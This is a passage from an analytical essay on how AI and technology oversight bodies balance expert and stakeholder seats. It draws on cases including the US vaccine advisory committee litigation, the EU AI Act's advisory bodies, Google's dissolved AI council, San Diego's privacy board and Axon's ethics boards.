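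### When the labels are correct

Better labelling might not be enough. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, argues that the two labels do harm even when officials apply them properly. The Act requires every committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and the functions it performs. Brown argues that officials have applied a double standard in meeting this requirement, judging experts only on professional competence and representatives only on political interests.

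Experts, like representatives, have values and interests. Their discipline can also influence their advice, since a toxicologist and an economist will see different problems in the same chemical. Scientists can even be an interest group, as universities are when they lobby for research money. Representatives, in turn, often have expertise from experience.

Brown also argues that this attempt to keep politics out of expert advice brings more of it in. Suppose two data scientists could advise the benefits office on its fraud threshold. One thinks missing a fraud is the worse mistake, and the other thinks freezing an honest family's payments is. If only competence counts, a minister can appoint people who all share the first view. Critics have no accepted way to object to the balance of opinion, so they have to attack the appointees' credentials. The minister's side will attack the critics'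 credentials in return, and a disagreement about fraud and hardship becomes an argument about who is a proper scientist. Brown sees this in the American disputes over global warming and sex education, which he thinks persist because people's values and interests conflict, whatever the state of the evidence.

Brown would replace the double standard with a single one, under which every member brings perspectives, whether social ones from experiences such as unemployment or illness or professional ones from training. Everyone on the committee, including the white male biologist, has a social perspective. Brown finds this approach in practice in the guidelines of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy may want an "industrial" or "environmental" perspective on a study committee, but it appoints nobody to speak for industry or environmentalists and expects all members to judge independently.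 It accepts a fair amount of bias as long as other members balance it, and treats a conflict of interest as a separate and narrower problem. Once appointed, members privately disclose their political opinions to one another and the staff, so that the Academy can add people if the group leans too far one way.

Brown admits that asking candidates about their opinions makes it easier for a government to select loyal ones, so he recommends public nominations and public comment as a safeguard. The Academy has not always achieved balance. Brown cites a campaign group's finding that at least 66 of 320 committee members had a long record of siding with industry, while nine had close ties to environmental or public interest groups.

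Constituency seats face a bigger difficulty. If every committee member must judge independently, a union cannot instruct its delegate, so the union's members lose the control that made the seat answerable to them. Brown replies that advisory committees exist to deliberate, and that voting is just a way to finish when time runs out. This is persuasive for a committee whose report is one document among many, but less so when the law attaches consequences to a committee's vote.

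### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose a psychologist sits on the hiring body as an independent expert while a vendor pays her for advice, so that an interested party holds an expert seat. The mismatch is harmful because her colleagues will trust her opinion more than they would trust the same opinion from the vendor's sales director. She is fully accountable on paper, since the government can question and dismiss her, but in practice this depends on the government learning about the fee.

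The case is different if the government gives the seat for disabled jobseekers to the lawyer who has sued employers for fifteen years. An expert then holds a constituency seat, and the jobseekers neither chose her nor can remove her. She may serve them better than anyone they would have elected. But if she agrees to a bad compromise, she has to explain it only to the government, which may have wanted it. The jobseekers also lose the argument that nobody represented them, because the government can point to her seat.

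Sometimes the group's seat goes to an organisation with other interests. A disability charity might also run a paid service that certifies software as accessible, so that the vendors it is supposed to challenge are its customers. Such ties are common in health care. Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017 that at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The money does not prove that these organisations misrepresent patients, and many could not run their services without it. But it does weaken accountability. The charity can recall its delegate, but it has no reason to do so if the delegate is protecting the charity's income, and most disabled jobseekers are not members and cannot vote on it. American ethics rules would not cover this case, because GAO's proposal to ask representatives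 about their other interests was not adopted.

The last kind is a nominal seat-holder, who has the right tie or title but lacks the knowledge that the work requires. A jobseekers' delegate may receive a 90-page test report two days before a vote and follow the chair's advice because she has no means of questioning it. Her organisation can remove her for voting the wrong way, but it will find it much harder to tell whether she gave in, misunderstood the report or had no real chance of assessing it. The same gap is worse in an expert seat, because the holder was appointed only for their knowledge. It is also harder to spot there, because a nominal expert usually has an impressive title from another field.

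A mislabelled member can still give good advice. The psychologist may be right about the software, and the charity may have fought hard for its members. But in all four cases the rules attached to the label check for the wrong thing, and the consequences usually fall on people other than the official who chose it. The engineer from the software company could fit two of the descriptions. She would be an interested party if her employer sold hiring tools, and she would hold a group's seat that the group had not given her.

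### The vaccine committee

American courts have occasionally had to decide whether a committee's members fit its purpose, and they have not agreed on how. Brown describes three of the cases. In 1983 a coalition of anti-hunger groups challenged a presidential committee on cutting government costs, made up almost entirely of company executives. The appeals court held that the requirement for committees to be "fairly balanced" was meant to give people directly affected by a committee's work some representation on it. Six years later, three appeals judges reached three different conclusions about a complaint that the Department of Agriculture's committee on microbes in food had no consumer representatives. One of them thought courts could not settle such questions, because every American eats and could claim to represent consumers. In 1999 another court distinguished balance of viewpoint from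 balance of function. It decided that a board reviewing the design of a study on diesel fumes needed only scientific skill, so the mine owners affected by the study had no right to a seat.

An important recent case is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its votes have legal effects, such as requiring insurers to pay for the vaccines it recommends. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and named the first replacements two days later. He also removed members of medical organisations from the committee's working groups, calling those organisations "special interest groups". This was a relabelling too, because the department was now describing people who had reviewed evidence for the committee as lobbyists.

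The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, decided that they would probably win and granted part of the preliminary injunction they had requested. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that at most six of the fifteen current members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six had joined in late February, after the groups filed their request, and he assumed without checking that they were qualified. Of the other thirteen members, at most four had such experience.

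Most of the people who failed his test had strong credentials in other fields. They included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician, a transplant surgeon, a paediatric cardiologist and a professor of operations management who had written two papers on vaccines, both published within months of his appointment. Murphy accepted that many members were experts in their own fields. They were nominal experts on this committee because its charter requires knowledge of immunisation or experience in using vaccines, researching them or assessing their safety.

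The government argued that the committee was balanced because all its members had advanced degrees and, as a group, a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy gave three answers.

- The law requires balance for "the functions to be performed", and this committee's function is specifically to advise on vaccines. Federal regulations add that a technical committee should include people with relevant qualifications.
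- People without the expertise cannot supply the other kind of balance either. He reasoned that a committee of non-experts does not contain a fair range of the views held by vaccine specialists, because its members hold no views from within that community.
- The method of selection pointed the same way. Choosing members had normally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. This time it took less than four months even on the most favourable reading of the dates, and the department published no official call for nominations.

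The finding is provisional. The government had given the court little more than the short biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy allowed that further evidence might show more expertise. He also did not rule on the complaint that Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee. The medical groups said most of its members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. The ruling illustrates the double standard Brown criticised. The judge could measure competence against a charter, so he relied on competence. If Kennedy had appointed fifteen experienced vaccine researchers who all agreed with him, the medical groups' claim about competence would have been much weaker, but their main worry about the advice would have been the same.

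A strict competence test could also shut out people who belong on the committee. The committee's plan for a balanced membership lists "consumer issues" among the specialties to consider, alongside paediatrics and nursing. A parent who has organised vaccination drives in a poor neighbourhood might know very little immunology. The test works for expert seats, but a committee that also wants that parent has to give her a seat with a different label.

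Murphy's order blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. It also suspended the new committee's votes and a separate cut in the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines. The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that, at the hearing on 6 October 2026, the government's lawyer asked the court to lift the block so that Kennedy could reconstitute the committee. The lawyer argued that new appointments were pointless while a judge might block them too. The lawyer for the medical groups answered that the order was protecting public health.

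The appeal judges' doubts were about the remedy. David Barron, the chief judge, complained that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for blocking the appointees, and that it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge could not tell what the order was based on. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If it lifts the block because of these doubts, it will not have decided that the members were qualified.

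Enforcing the label has disrupted the committee's work, because courts can remove members who do not fit their seats but cannot easily replace them. By the time of the hearing, the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings, and the government said the committee lacked the quorum to make recommendations on flu shots.

### Labels on AI bodies

The European Commission has more detailed labels than the United States. Its 2016 general rules for expert groups divide members into five types.

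| Type | Who the members are | What the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals in a personal capacity | Independent action in the public interest; a published declaration of interests |
| B | Individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share | Speaking for the common position, not for one organisation; an entry in the EU's lobbying register |
| C | Organisations, including companies, charities, unions, universities, law firms and consultancies | Choosing their own delegate; an entry in the lobbying register |
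| D | National, regional and local authorities of member states | Speaking for the authority |
| E | Other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations | Speaking for the body |

These rules close part of the gap that GAO found. An organisation that sits as a stakeholder does not have to file a declaration of interests, but the lobbying register gives outsiders some information about its finances. A toxicologist could not easily sit as the representative of toxicology, because she would obviously belong in type A.

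However, two of the categories have mismatches built in. Type B members represent an interest that stakeholders share, and those stakeholders may propose names, but the Commission appoints the members. It could follow its rules exactly and appoint the lawyer as the type B voice of disabled jobseekers, and they would have no power to remove her. Type C includes both trade unions and consultancies, although a union answers to its members and a consultancy has clients whose interests it may prefer not to discuss.

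The AI Act's Advisory Forum fits none of these types neatly. Its task of providing technical expertise suggests type A, and the Commission announced it, together with the Scientific Panel, as "independent expert support". But its membership is balanced between commercial and non-commercial stakeholders, as in types B and C. A software company employee who defends the company's position there does nothing wrong as a stakeholder, but would be seriously at fault as an independent expert.

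With two labels available, the Commission can answer every complaint. If a charity objects that a member is biased towards industry, the Commission can reply that industry is entitled to a place. If a cleaners' union objects that nobody on the Forum has worked under an algorithmic manager, the Commission can reply that the law requires expertise in AI. Both replies are accurate, but together they leave no standard that a member could fail. Readers of the Forum's first opinion will also need to know whether the members agreed on the evidence or those representing interests struck a bargain, because the two deserve different weight. GAO recommended that American committees state this in their reports, but lists that recommendation, too, as never implemented.

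The label on the UN's scientific panel is clearer, but the problem is how governments read it. Members serve in a personal capacity, though the UN also considered regional balance in choosing them. The American ethics office's point about the word "represent" applies here, since a rule about the mix of members is not an instruction to any of them. The UN could reasonably choose a Kenyan epidemiologist partly because the panel had too few Africans, and still forbid her government to instruct her. In Brown's terms, she would bring a social perspective as well as a professional one.

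Problems arise if people expect more of her, as China's and Iran's delegates seemed to when they spoke of developing countries' needs and voice. If she followed the rule and the panel's report included little about, for example, the cost of computing power in poor countries, the governments that had supported her could hold nobody responsible.

The panel probably also has interested parties in expert seats, since a few members work for large technology companies and the UN only asks them to disclose their interests. Whether disclosure is enough depends on what the panel does when it discusses those companies' products.

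The vaccine case suggests that expert seats also need a precise definition of expertise. Murphy could compare fifteen people with a charter that named the knowledge they needed, but the Scientific Panel's requirement, "expertise in AI", covers researchers who study medical images, language models, robots and the law. If the panel had to judge whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a specialist in medical images would meet that requirement but might be an expert in name only, as the transplant surgeon was on vaccines. With 60 members, the panel can probably find somebody suitable for most questions, but a company's board of five or eight often cannot.

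A dispute over one seat quickly ended Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google announced the eight-member council on 26 March 2019 and planned for it to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google treated hers as an expert seat, introducing her as an expert on public policy and stating that members would give their individual perspectives and not speak for their institutions.

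Few people treated it as one. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for James's removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. They argued that people who already faced discrimination were the most likely to suffer from biased AI systems. According to the petition, those who chose her defended the decision as "diversity of thought", which is a reason to give a seat to a viewpoint. James defended herself on another basis the following week in the Washington Post, recalling that she had been one of the Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia.

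If James was there as a policy expert, the question was what she knew that would help Google make decisions about facial recognition. If she was there to represent conservatives, the questions were whether conservatives had any part in choosing her, and why the transgender people whom the petition's signers worried about had no seat of their own. Google never settled which role she had, so her critics and supporters judged her by different standards. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within days. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

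## Can oversight be designed to supply both?

Google's council used one seat to supply both representation and expertise, and had no rules for either. Other designs separate the two roles by putting experts and stakeholders on different bodies, reserving seats for each on one body, or giving each group its own questions to answer. A 2026 proposal would go further and let affected groups help stop a project.

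### Separate bodies

The EU's AI Act puts independent experts on the Scientific Panel and stakeholders on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. This makes each member's role clear, so a union official can argue openly for the union's members without anyone mistaking the argument for a neutral finding.

Problems arise when the two bodies disagree. Suppose an agency that oversees hiring software has an expert panel and a jobseekers' forum. The panel reports that interview scores predict job performance equally well for disabled and other applicants. The forum reports that many disabled applicants give up halfway through the interview. Both may be right, because the panel's data cover only people who finished. But neither body is responsible for noticing this, and the agency can adopt whichever report it prefers. The articles of the AI Act that create the EU's two bodies don't oblige either to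 answer the other, so the Commission, which appoints nearly all the members of both, has to reconcile their advice.

*AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a report by Stanford law students, compares four kinds of American institution that might oversee AI in policing and the courts. It favours pairing representative decision-makers with permanent technical staff. The closest of the four to this design is the sentencing commission, where people from different parts of the justice system set guidelines for judges with help from the commission's own researchers, and revise them as results come in. The researchers work for the representatives instead of reporting separately, so conflicts between the data and someone's experience come up within the commission. The report judges the models against six design criteria and does not measure outcomes. None of the four did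 well on all six, and sentencing commissions are harder to create than advisory committees.

Where two bodies already exist, the easiest fix is to require the agency to answer both reports in one document and explain where it preferred one to the other. Astrachan and colleagues point out that GAO gains influence because departments must respond to its recommendations. But a department can respond and then do nothing, as happened with several of GAO's proposals on committee labels.

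### Reserved seats

A law can instead put both groups on one body and fix the number of seats for each. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. The consortium has 14 seats, according to the section of the law reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack.

| Seats | Holders | Appointed by |
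|---|---|---|
| 4 | Representatives of universities, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Representatives of labour organisations whose workers are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Representatives of stakeholder groups "with relevant expertise and experience", such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |
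| 4 | Experts in technology and AI, to provide technical assistance | Secretary of Government Operations |

The fixed numbers in the final law make a difference because they guarantee labour three seats. A March 2025 draft, listed in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, named much the same categories but set no number for any of them, so a single union official might have satisfied the requirement for labour.

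Under California's CalCompute law, the Speaker of the Assembly chooses the unions' representatives, and no union can recall a member who lets it down. The Secretary, a member of the governor's cabinet, fills eight of the consortium's 14 seats, a majority. The academic seats, however, are labeled with unusual honesty. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California, so a delegate from that university has an interest in the result, and the law calls such members representatives, not independent experts.

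Members of the consortium receive only expenses, and the consortium dissolves when it delivers its report, due on 1 January 2027. A month before that deadline, it was still preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). If the state builds the cluster, the labour members will have no seat from which to check whether the state follows their advice.

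San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board has a longer record. It advises the mayor and council on surveillance technology, some of which uses AI. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21446* (2022) gives it nine unpaid members. They must include a lawyer, legal scholar or organisation's representative with expertise in privacy or civil rights, an auditor or accountant, a computer security professional and someone experienced in open government. At least four more must come from "equity-focused organizations" that serve communities historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. Nobody may join if they work for, or have a financial interest in, a company that sells surveillance equipment or data products. This rule applies to every seat, so it closes the gap that American federal rules leave for representatives.

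The mayor appoints the members and the council confirms them. One of the first members co-owned a flooring business, and her brother had been murdered in his own flooring shop. The police had used smart streetlights to find the killer, and the City of San Diego's *Appointments to the Privacy Advisory Board* records that the mayor chose her for "victim advocate insight". The ordinance has no category for victim advocates. People whose cases the cameras helped to solve are also affected by surveillance, but the council had left them out when it decided which communities deserved seats.

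The board's worst problem was empty seats. It lost three members between February and April 2024, according to the local public broadcaster, KPBS (2024). By July more than half the seats were vacant, so the board could not reach its quorum of five, and it had not met since May. The mayor had sent the council no replacements. According to KPBS's *San Diego council president calls for nominations to Privacy Advisory Board* (2024), the mayor's spokeswoman said the seats were hard to fill because volunteers needed specific qualifications, such as those for the computer specialist and accountant seats. But three of the vacant seats were for equity-focused organisations, which the city defines fairly broadly, and another was for a lawyer.

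The San Diego City Council then made the appointments itself. Its *City Council appointments and reappointments to the Privacy Advisory Board* (2024) lists two people appointed to lawyers' seats and one to an equity seat, with two seats left open. If three equity seats had been vacant, the two left open were probably both equity seats. So the lawyers' seats filled first, even though the council had designed the board to give surveilled communities the largest share.

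The board has since recovered. Ted Womack, who took that equity seat, has a new term and is now vice chair, according to the City of San Diego's *Board Members*. He works for Alliance San Diego, a community organisation. A full board still depends on city departments to send it technologies to review, and in 2024 they had submitted few of the hundreds of existing surveillance technologies they had identified.

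### Aims for the public, means for the experts

Another way to use both groups is to give them different questions. The public or its representatives decide what a system is for and how much harm it may do, and experts work out how to stay within those limits. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended this kind of division for democracies in general.

Dividing the decision between affected people and experts works well at the benefits office, up to a point. At a threshold of 60, the fraud software freezes 5.5 honest claimants for every fraud it catches, and at 85 it freezes about 0.8. A panel of claimants could set a limit of three honest people frozen per fraud caught, and data scientists could then find the lowest threshold that complies, without either group needing the other's skills.

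But the method used can cause harm that the limit does not cover. The office could check a frozen claim by demanding three months of bank statements within ten days, or by looking up payroll records itself. Both methods might satisfy the three-to-one rule. Claimants would care a great deal which one the office used, but specialists who saw the choice as a technical detail would probably pick the cheaper one.

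People's aims also change once they know what is possible. A panel that settled on three to one when each check took six weeks might accept ten to one if a check took two days and payments continued in the meantime. Its members cannot set a sensible limit until the experts tell them which procedures the office could run.

For the most serious AI risks, nobody can measure whether a system is within the accepted limit. Suppose a citizens' body accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model will cause a disaster. One respected expert estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. The first estimate puts the model over the limit and the second puts it under, so whoever picks the estimate decides whether to release the model.

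California's law divides the questions roughly this way. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose their own safeguards and publish both. The legislature set the size of harm that counts but not the probability that makes a risk "material", so the companies' specialists decide part of the aim as well as the means.

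Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, tried a similar division. From 2002 its Citizens Council, made up of 30 members of the public, discussed questions of value, while separate committees appraised the treatments. In 2006 most of the council's members thought the health service should sometimes pay more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger of death. NICE did not adopt this "rule of rescue" in its 2008 guidance on social value judgements, because the money would have to come from other patients. That reason is respectable, but it is a judgement about aims, and most of the council had judged differently.

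A looser arrangement passes these tests. Experts present several options with the consequences of each, the representatives choose, and the experts must consult the representatives again whenever a later technical choice would shift harm from one group to another. Sentencing commissions come close to this arrangement, but they are slow.

### A veto for affected groups

All these designs let somebody else override affected people. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want to change that for AI research with military or surveillance uses. They propose that universities, funders and others set up bodies of eight to ten people that could stop a transfer or deployment, though not the research itself or its publication. Affected communities would appoint two or three of the members from among their own people. These members would have the same vote as the researchers,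 ethicists and lawyers, and would get stipends, training, travel costs and independent legal advice. A veto would need a trigger defined in advance, such as mass surveillance of an ethnic minority, and researchers could appeal.

Representatives of an affected group can have equal votes and still be unable to block a decision. Suppose a nine-member body decides by simple majority whether an employer may use a hiring tool, and its three delegates representing jobseekers all oppose it. Approval takes five votes, so the other six members can approve the tool without them. The delegates can stop it only if at least two of the six join them.

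The delegates' votes still matter when the other six members are divided. If each of the six independently had a 70% chance of voting yes, the tool would pass only 42% of the time if the delegates all opposed it, but 90% of the time if each delegate also had a 70% chance of voting yes. But if the six share a training and an outlook, as experts often do, they will usually vote together and outvote the delegates.

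A higher threshold helps less than one might expect. If approval needs q of n votes, k members voting together can block it when n − k is less than q. Three delegates on a nine-member body can therefore block a decision only if approval needs at least seven votes.

| Approval rule (nine members) | Can the other six approve without the delegates? | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5 votes) | Yes, with a vote to spare | The three delegates plus two others |
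| Two-thirds (6 votes) | Yes, if all six agree | The three delegates plus one other |
| Seven votes | No | Any three members |
| Majority of all members, including two of the three delegates | No | Any two delegates, or any five members |

The seven-vote rule gives a veto to any three of the nine members, including three who are friendly to the vendor. Only the last rule gives the delegates a power that the other members don't have.

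Blocking also preserves the default outcome. Three members can keep a new tool out when the body votes on approving it, but they can also keep an existing tool running when the body votes on withdrawing it.

By these standards, the proposal from Sahoo and colleagues is weaker than its language suggests. They write that community objections should "block projects rather than merely inform them", but their sample charter gives the veto to the committee as a whole. Only two of its eight members come from affected communities, and a veto needs five votes, so those two must persuade three of the other six. If the committee misses its 30-day deadline for deciding on a grant, the project goes ahead. By contrast, under research ethics boards, which they cite as a precedent, a study cannot start until the board approves it.

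The paper's mathematical model also cannot show that a veto would work, because it assumes that result. It starts from the idea that responsibility dissolves in a long chain of people. With six actors who each coordinate with 95% probability, the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. With a veto, the model sets that share to 100% by definition.

Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile governments might capture a veto body and use it to suppress research. To protect against this, they propose narrow triggers, publicly stated reasons, appeals and expiry dates. They expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which is short compared with research projects that last years.

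They say less about what happens when several groups are affected. San Diego's surveilled communities and its victims of crime might disagree about whether the city should have the same streetlights. If both held a veto, the city could neither install the lights nor, once they were up, remove them. A veto also increases the harm from choosing the wrong holder. A charity that earns money by certifying software can do limited damage with one vote in nine, but much more with a veto it can use to block its clients' competitors.

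### Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

The best recent evidence on what gives participants power comes from three American cases. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analysed 22 documents from these cases, including contracts, policies, ordinances, evaluations and reports of public testimony. It examined how officials recorded what communities had said and whether it affected the decision.

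In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using its Family Screening Tool, which scores families when somebody calls the child welfare hotline about them. The county said community engagement was a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the outside participants listed in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations, a judge and similar participants, and Pandey and Saxena found no record in the official documents of any affected family taking part. Families interviewed for separate research had objected to treating signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child, but the documents don't show anyone considering that objection. Caseworkers, by contrast, could change results because they were allowed to depart from the score. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of calls selected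 for investigation, and the caseworkers reduced it to 9%.

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and connected it to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses, without a public hearing or a council vote. Opponents then organised for years and spoke at council hearings. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. In 2021 it passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology, with an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define. Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted", predicted that repeated extensions would leave the ordinance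 with little effect.

Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". Officials are accountable for what they have recorded, and they choose the categories of the record before anyone speaks. A worry about data security fits a category and gets an answer, but when someone demands that the system not be used at all, officials treat the demand as one more preference to outweigh or drop it.

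Oakland in California partly escaped. Its Privacy Advisory Commission reviews surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council may approve a purchase only after considering the commission's recommendation, and must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safe. Pandey and Saxena name four conditions behind the difference:

- The law provided for refusal before any particular consultation began.
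- The commission is outside the police department.
- The department has to justify the technology, so residents do not have to prove harm.
- Annual reports reopen the question after the purchase.

These conditions resemble a blocking rule, since the technology is kept out until the city approves it. But the elected council holds the power to refuse. The commission only makes recommendations, which the council can reject after considering them. Access to information was the other weak point. The commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit by Secure Justice, a campaign group, accused the police and the City Attorney's office of withholding documents it had asked for.

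The study cannot show that the four conditions caused the escape, because all four occur together in one city, which also had experienced campaigners and a recent fight over a surveillance centre at its port. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate different versions of the trap, so they could not find out how common it is. Both researchers coded all the documents, but they settled disagreements by discussion and published no measure of how often they had agreed. The documents also miss unrecorded influence, such as an official quietly dropping a feature after a meeting. The case for Oakland rests mainly on the wording of its ordinance, and the study describes no purchase that the commission stopped.

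Even so, comparing the three places is useful for anyone writing an oversight body's rules. Detroit's opponents were numerous, informed and persistent, but the police already had the contract.

### Axon's two boards

Companies that set up their own boards rarely accept such conditions. Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, formed an ethics board in 2018, mainly of specialists in AI, law and policing. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In spring 2022 its members voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the 12 members resigned, a day after Axon paused the project.

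The company then created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which draws more on community leaders. The change addressed one criticism of the old board, that too few of its members came from heavily policed neighbourhoods. But Axon could still ignore the advice it received, which was the problem that had made the old board's members resign.

The experts could embarrass the company by resigning together, and they did so once. That probably helped to keep the drones on hold, but a mass resignation works only the first time. Their earlier success on face recognition did not last. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Community members might also threaten to resign, and that could embarrass a company just as badly, but an organiser who resigns gives up her community's only seat.

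One of Axon's customers had more leverage than either of its boards. Dan Clark, a prosecutor in King County, Washington, told Astrachan and colleagues that he had refused to accept police reports written with Draft One, Axon's AI tool. Axon would not give him data on how often the tool made things up. His decision frustrated many of the county's 39 police agencies, but they could not use the tool for his cases without his agreement. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that outsiders can challenge companies' decisions about AI only if they can organise, if power is divided, and if they have independent information. Clark benefited from divided power, whereas Axon held all the power over both of its boards.

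### Pay, training and secrecy

None of these designs helps if members cannot do the work. Unpaid seats are easier for a law firm partner to take than for a cleaner who loses a shift for every meeting. Sahoo and colleagues suggest paying members $50 to $100 an hour, or $5,000 to $10,000 a year. At the hourly rate, a member who works ten hours a month would cost $6,000 to $12,000 a year, so three would cost at most $36,000. That is little compared with the price of most systems a body would review. Members may go easy on whoever pays them, but a fixed sum that the agency cannot withhold, for a term it cannot cut short, removes most of that pressure.

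Training is harder to get right. A course on machine learning will not enable a delegate representing jobseekers to check a 90-page test report in a weekend. She would gain more from a technical adviser whom the delegates choose and the body pays, much as Sahoo and colleagues propose giving community members their own lawyer. The adviser could tell her which pages matter and what to ask. Oakland's experience suggests that staff may matter more than stipends, since its volunteers knew what documents they wanted but had nobody to press for them.

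Confidentiality causes more trouble for a delegate than for an expert, because a delegate has people to consult. Under California's law, only staff with a specific need may see developers' reports on the risks of using their models internally, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. A union official on a body that handled such documents could not show them to the union. But she could still ask its members how many wrongful rejections they would accept to keep interviews short, without revealing trade secrets. The law also requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows, and to keep the full version for five years. An oversight body could demand the same, and could treat a missing document as a reason to refuse approval.

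### Speed and cost

Some decisions are too urgent for a full committee. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A body that needs 30 days to reach a view cannot help in the first week of such an incident. Astrachan and colleagues recommend a quick procedure for urgent matters alongside a slower one for audits, which in practice means that technical staff act first and the full body reviews what they did.

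Detroit's ordinance shows a risk of quick procedures. If the agency under supervision decides what counts as an emergency, it can use the exception whenever it finds the ordinary process inconvenient. To limit this, someone outside the agency should declare the emergency, and any emergency approval should lapse after a month unless the whole body, including its constituency members, votes to extend it.

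Open consultation is much cheaper than any seat, but very few people take part. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared government consultations on AI in Australia, which received 510 submissions, the United States, which received 326, and Colombia, which received 73. Even in Australia that is about one submission for every 50,000 people. In Colombia more than half came from academics. The study found little sign that officials had used what they received.

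A small town cannot afford a paid board with its own technical adviser to review every system its police or benefits office buys. Most of the thousands of American police departments are in that position, and companies such as Axon sell to them directly. A state could review each product once for all of them. It could then afford good staff and paid delegates, but it would have to choose a few delegates for millions of people. Residents of any one town would have little hope of knowing those delegates or replacing them.
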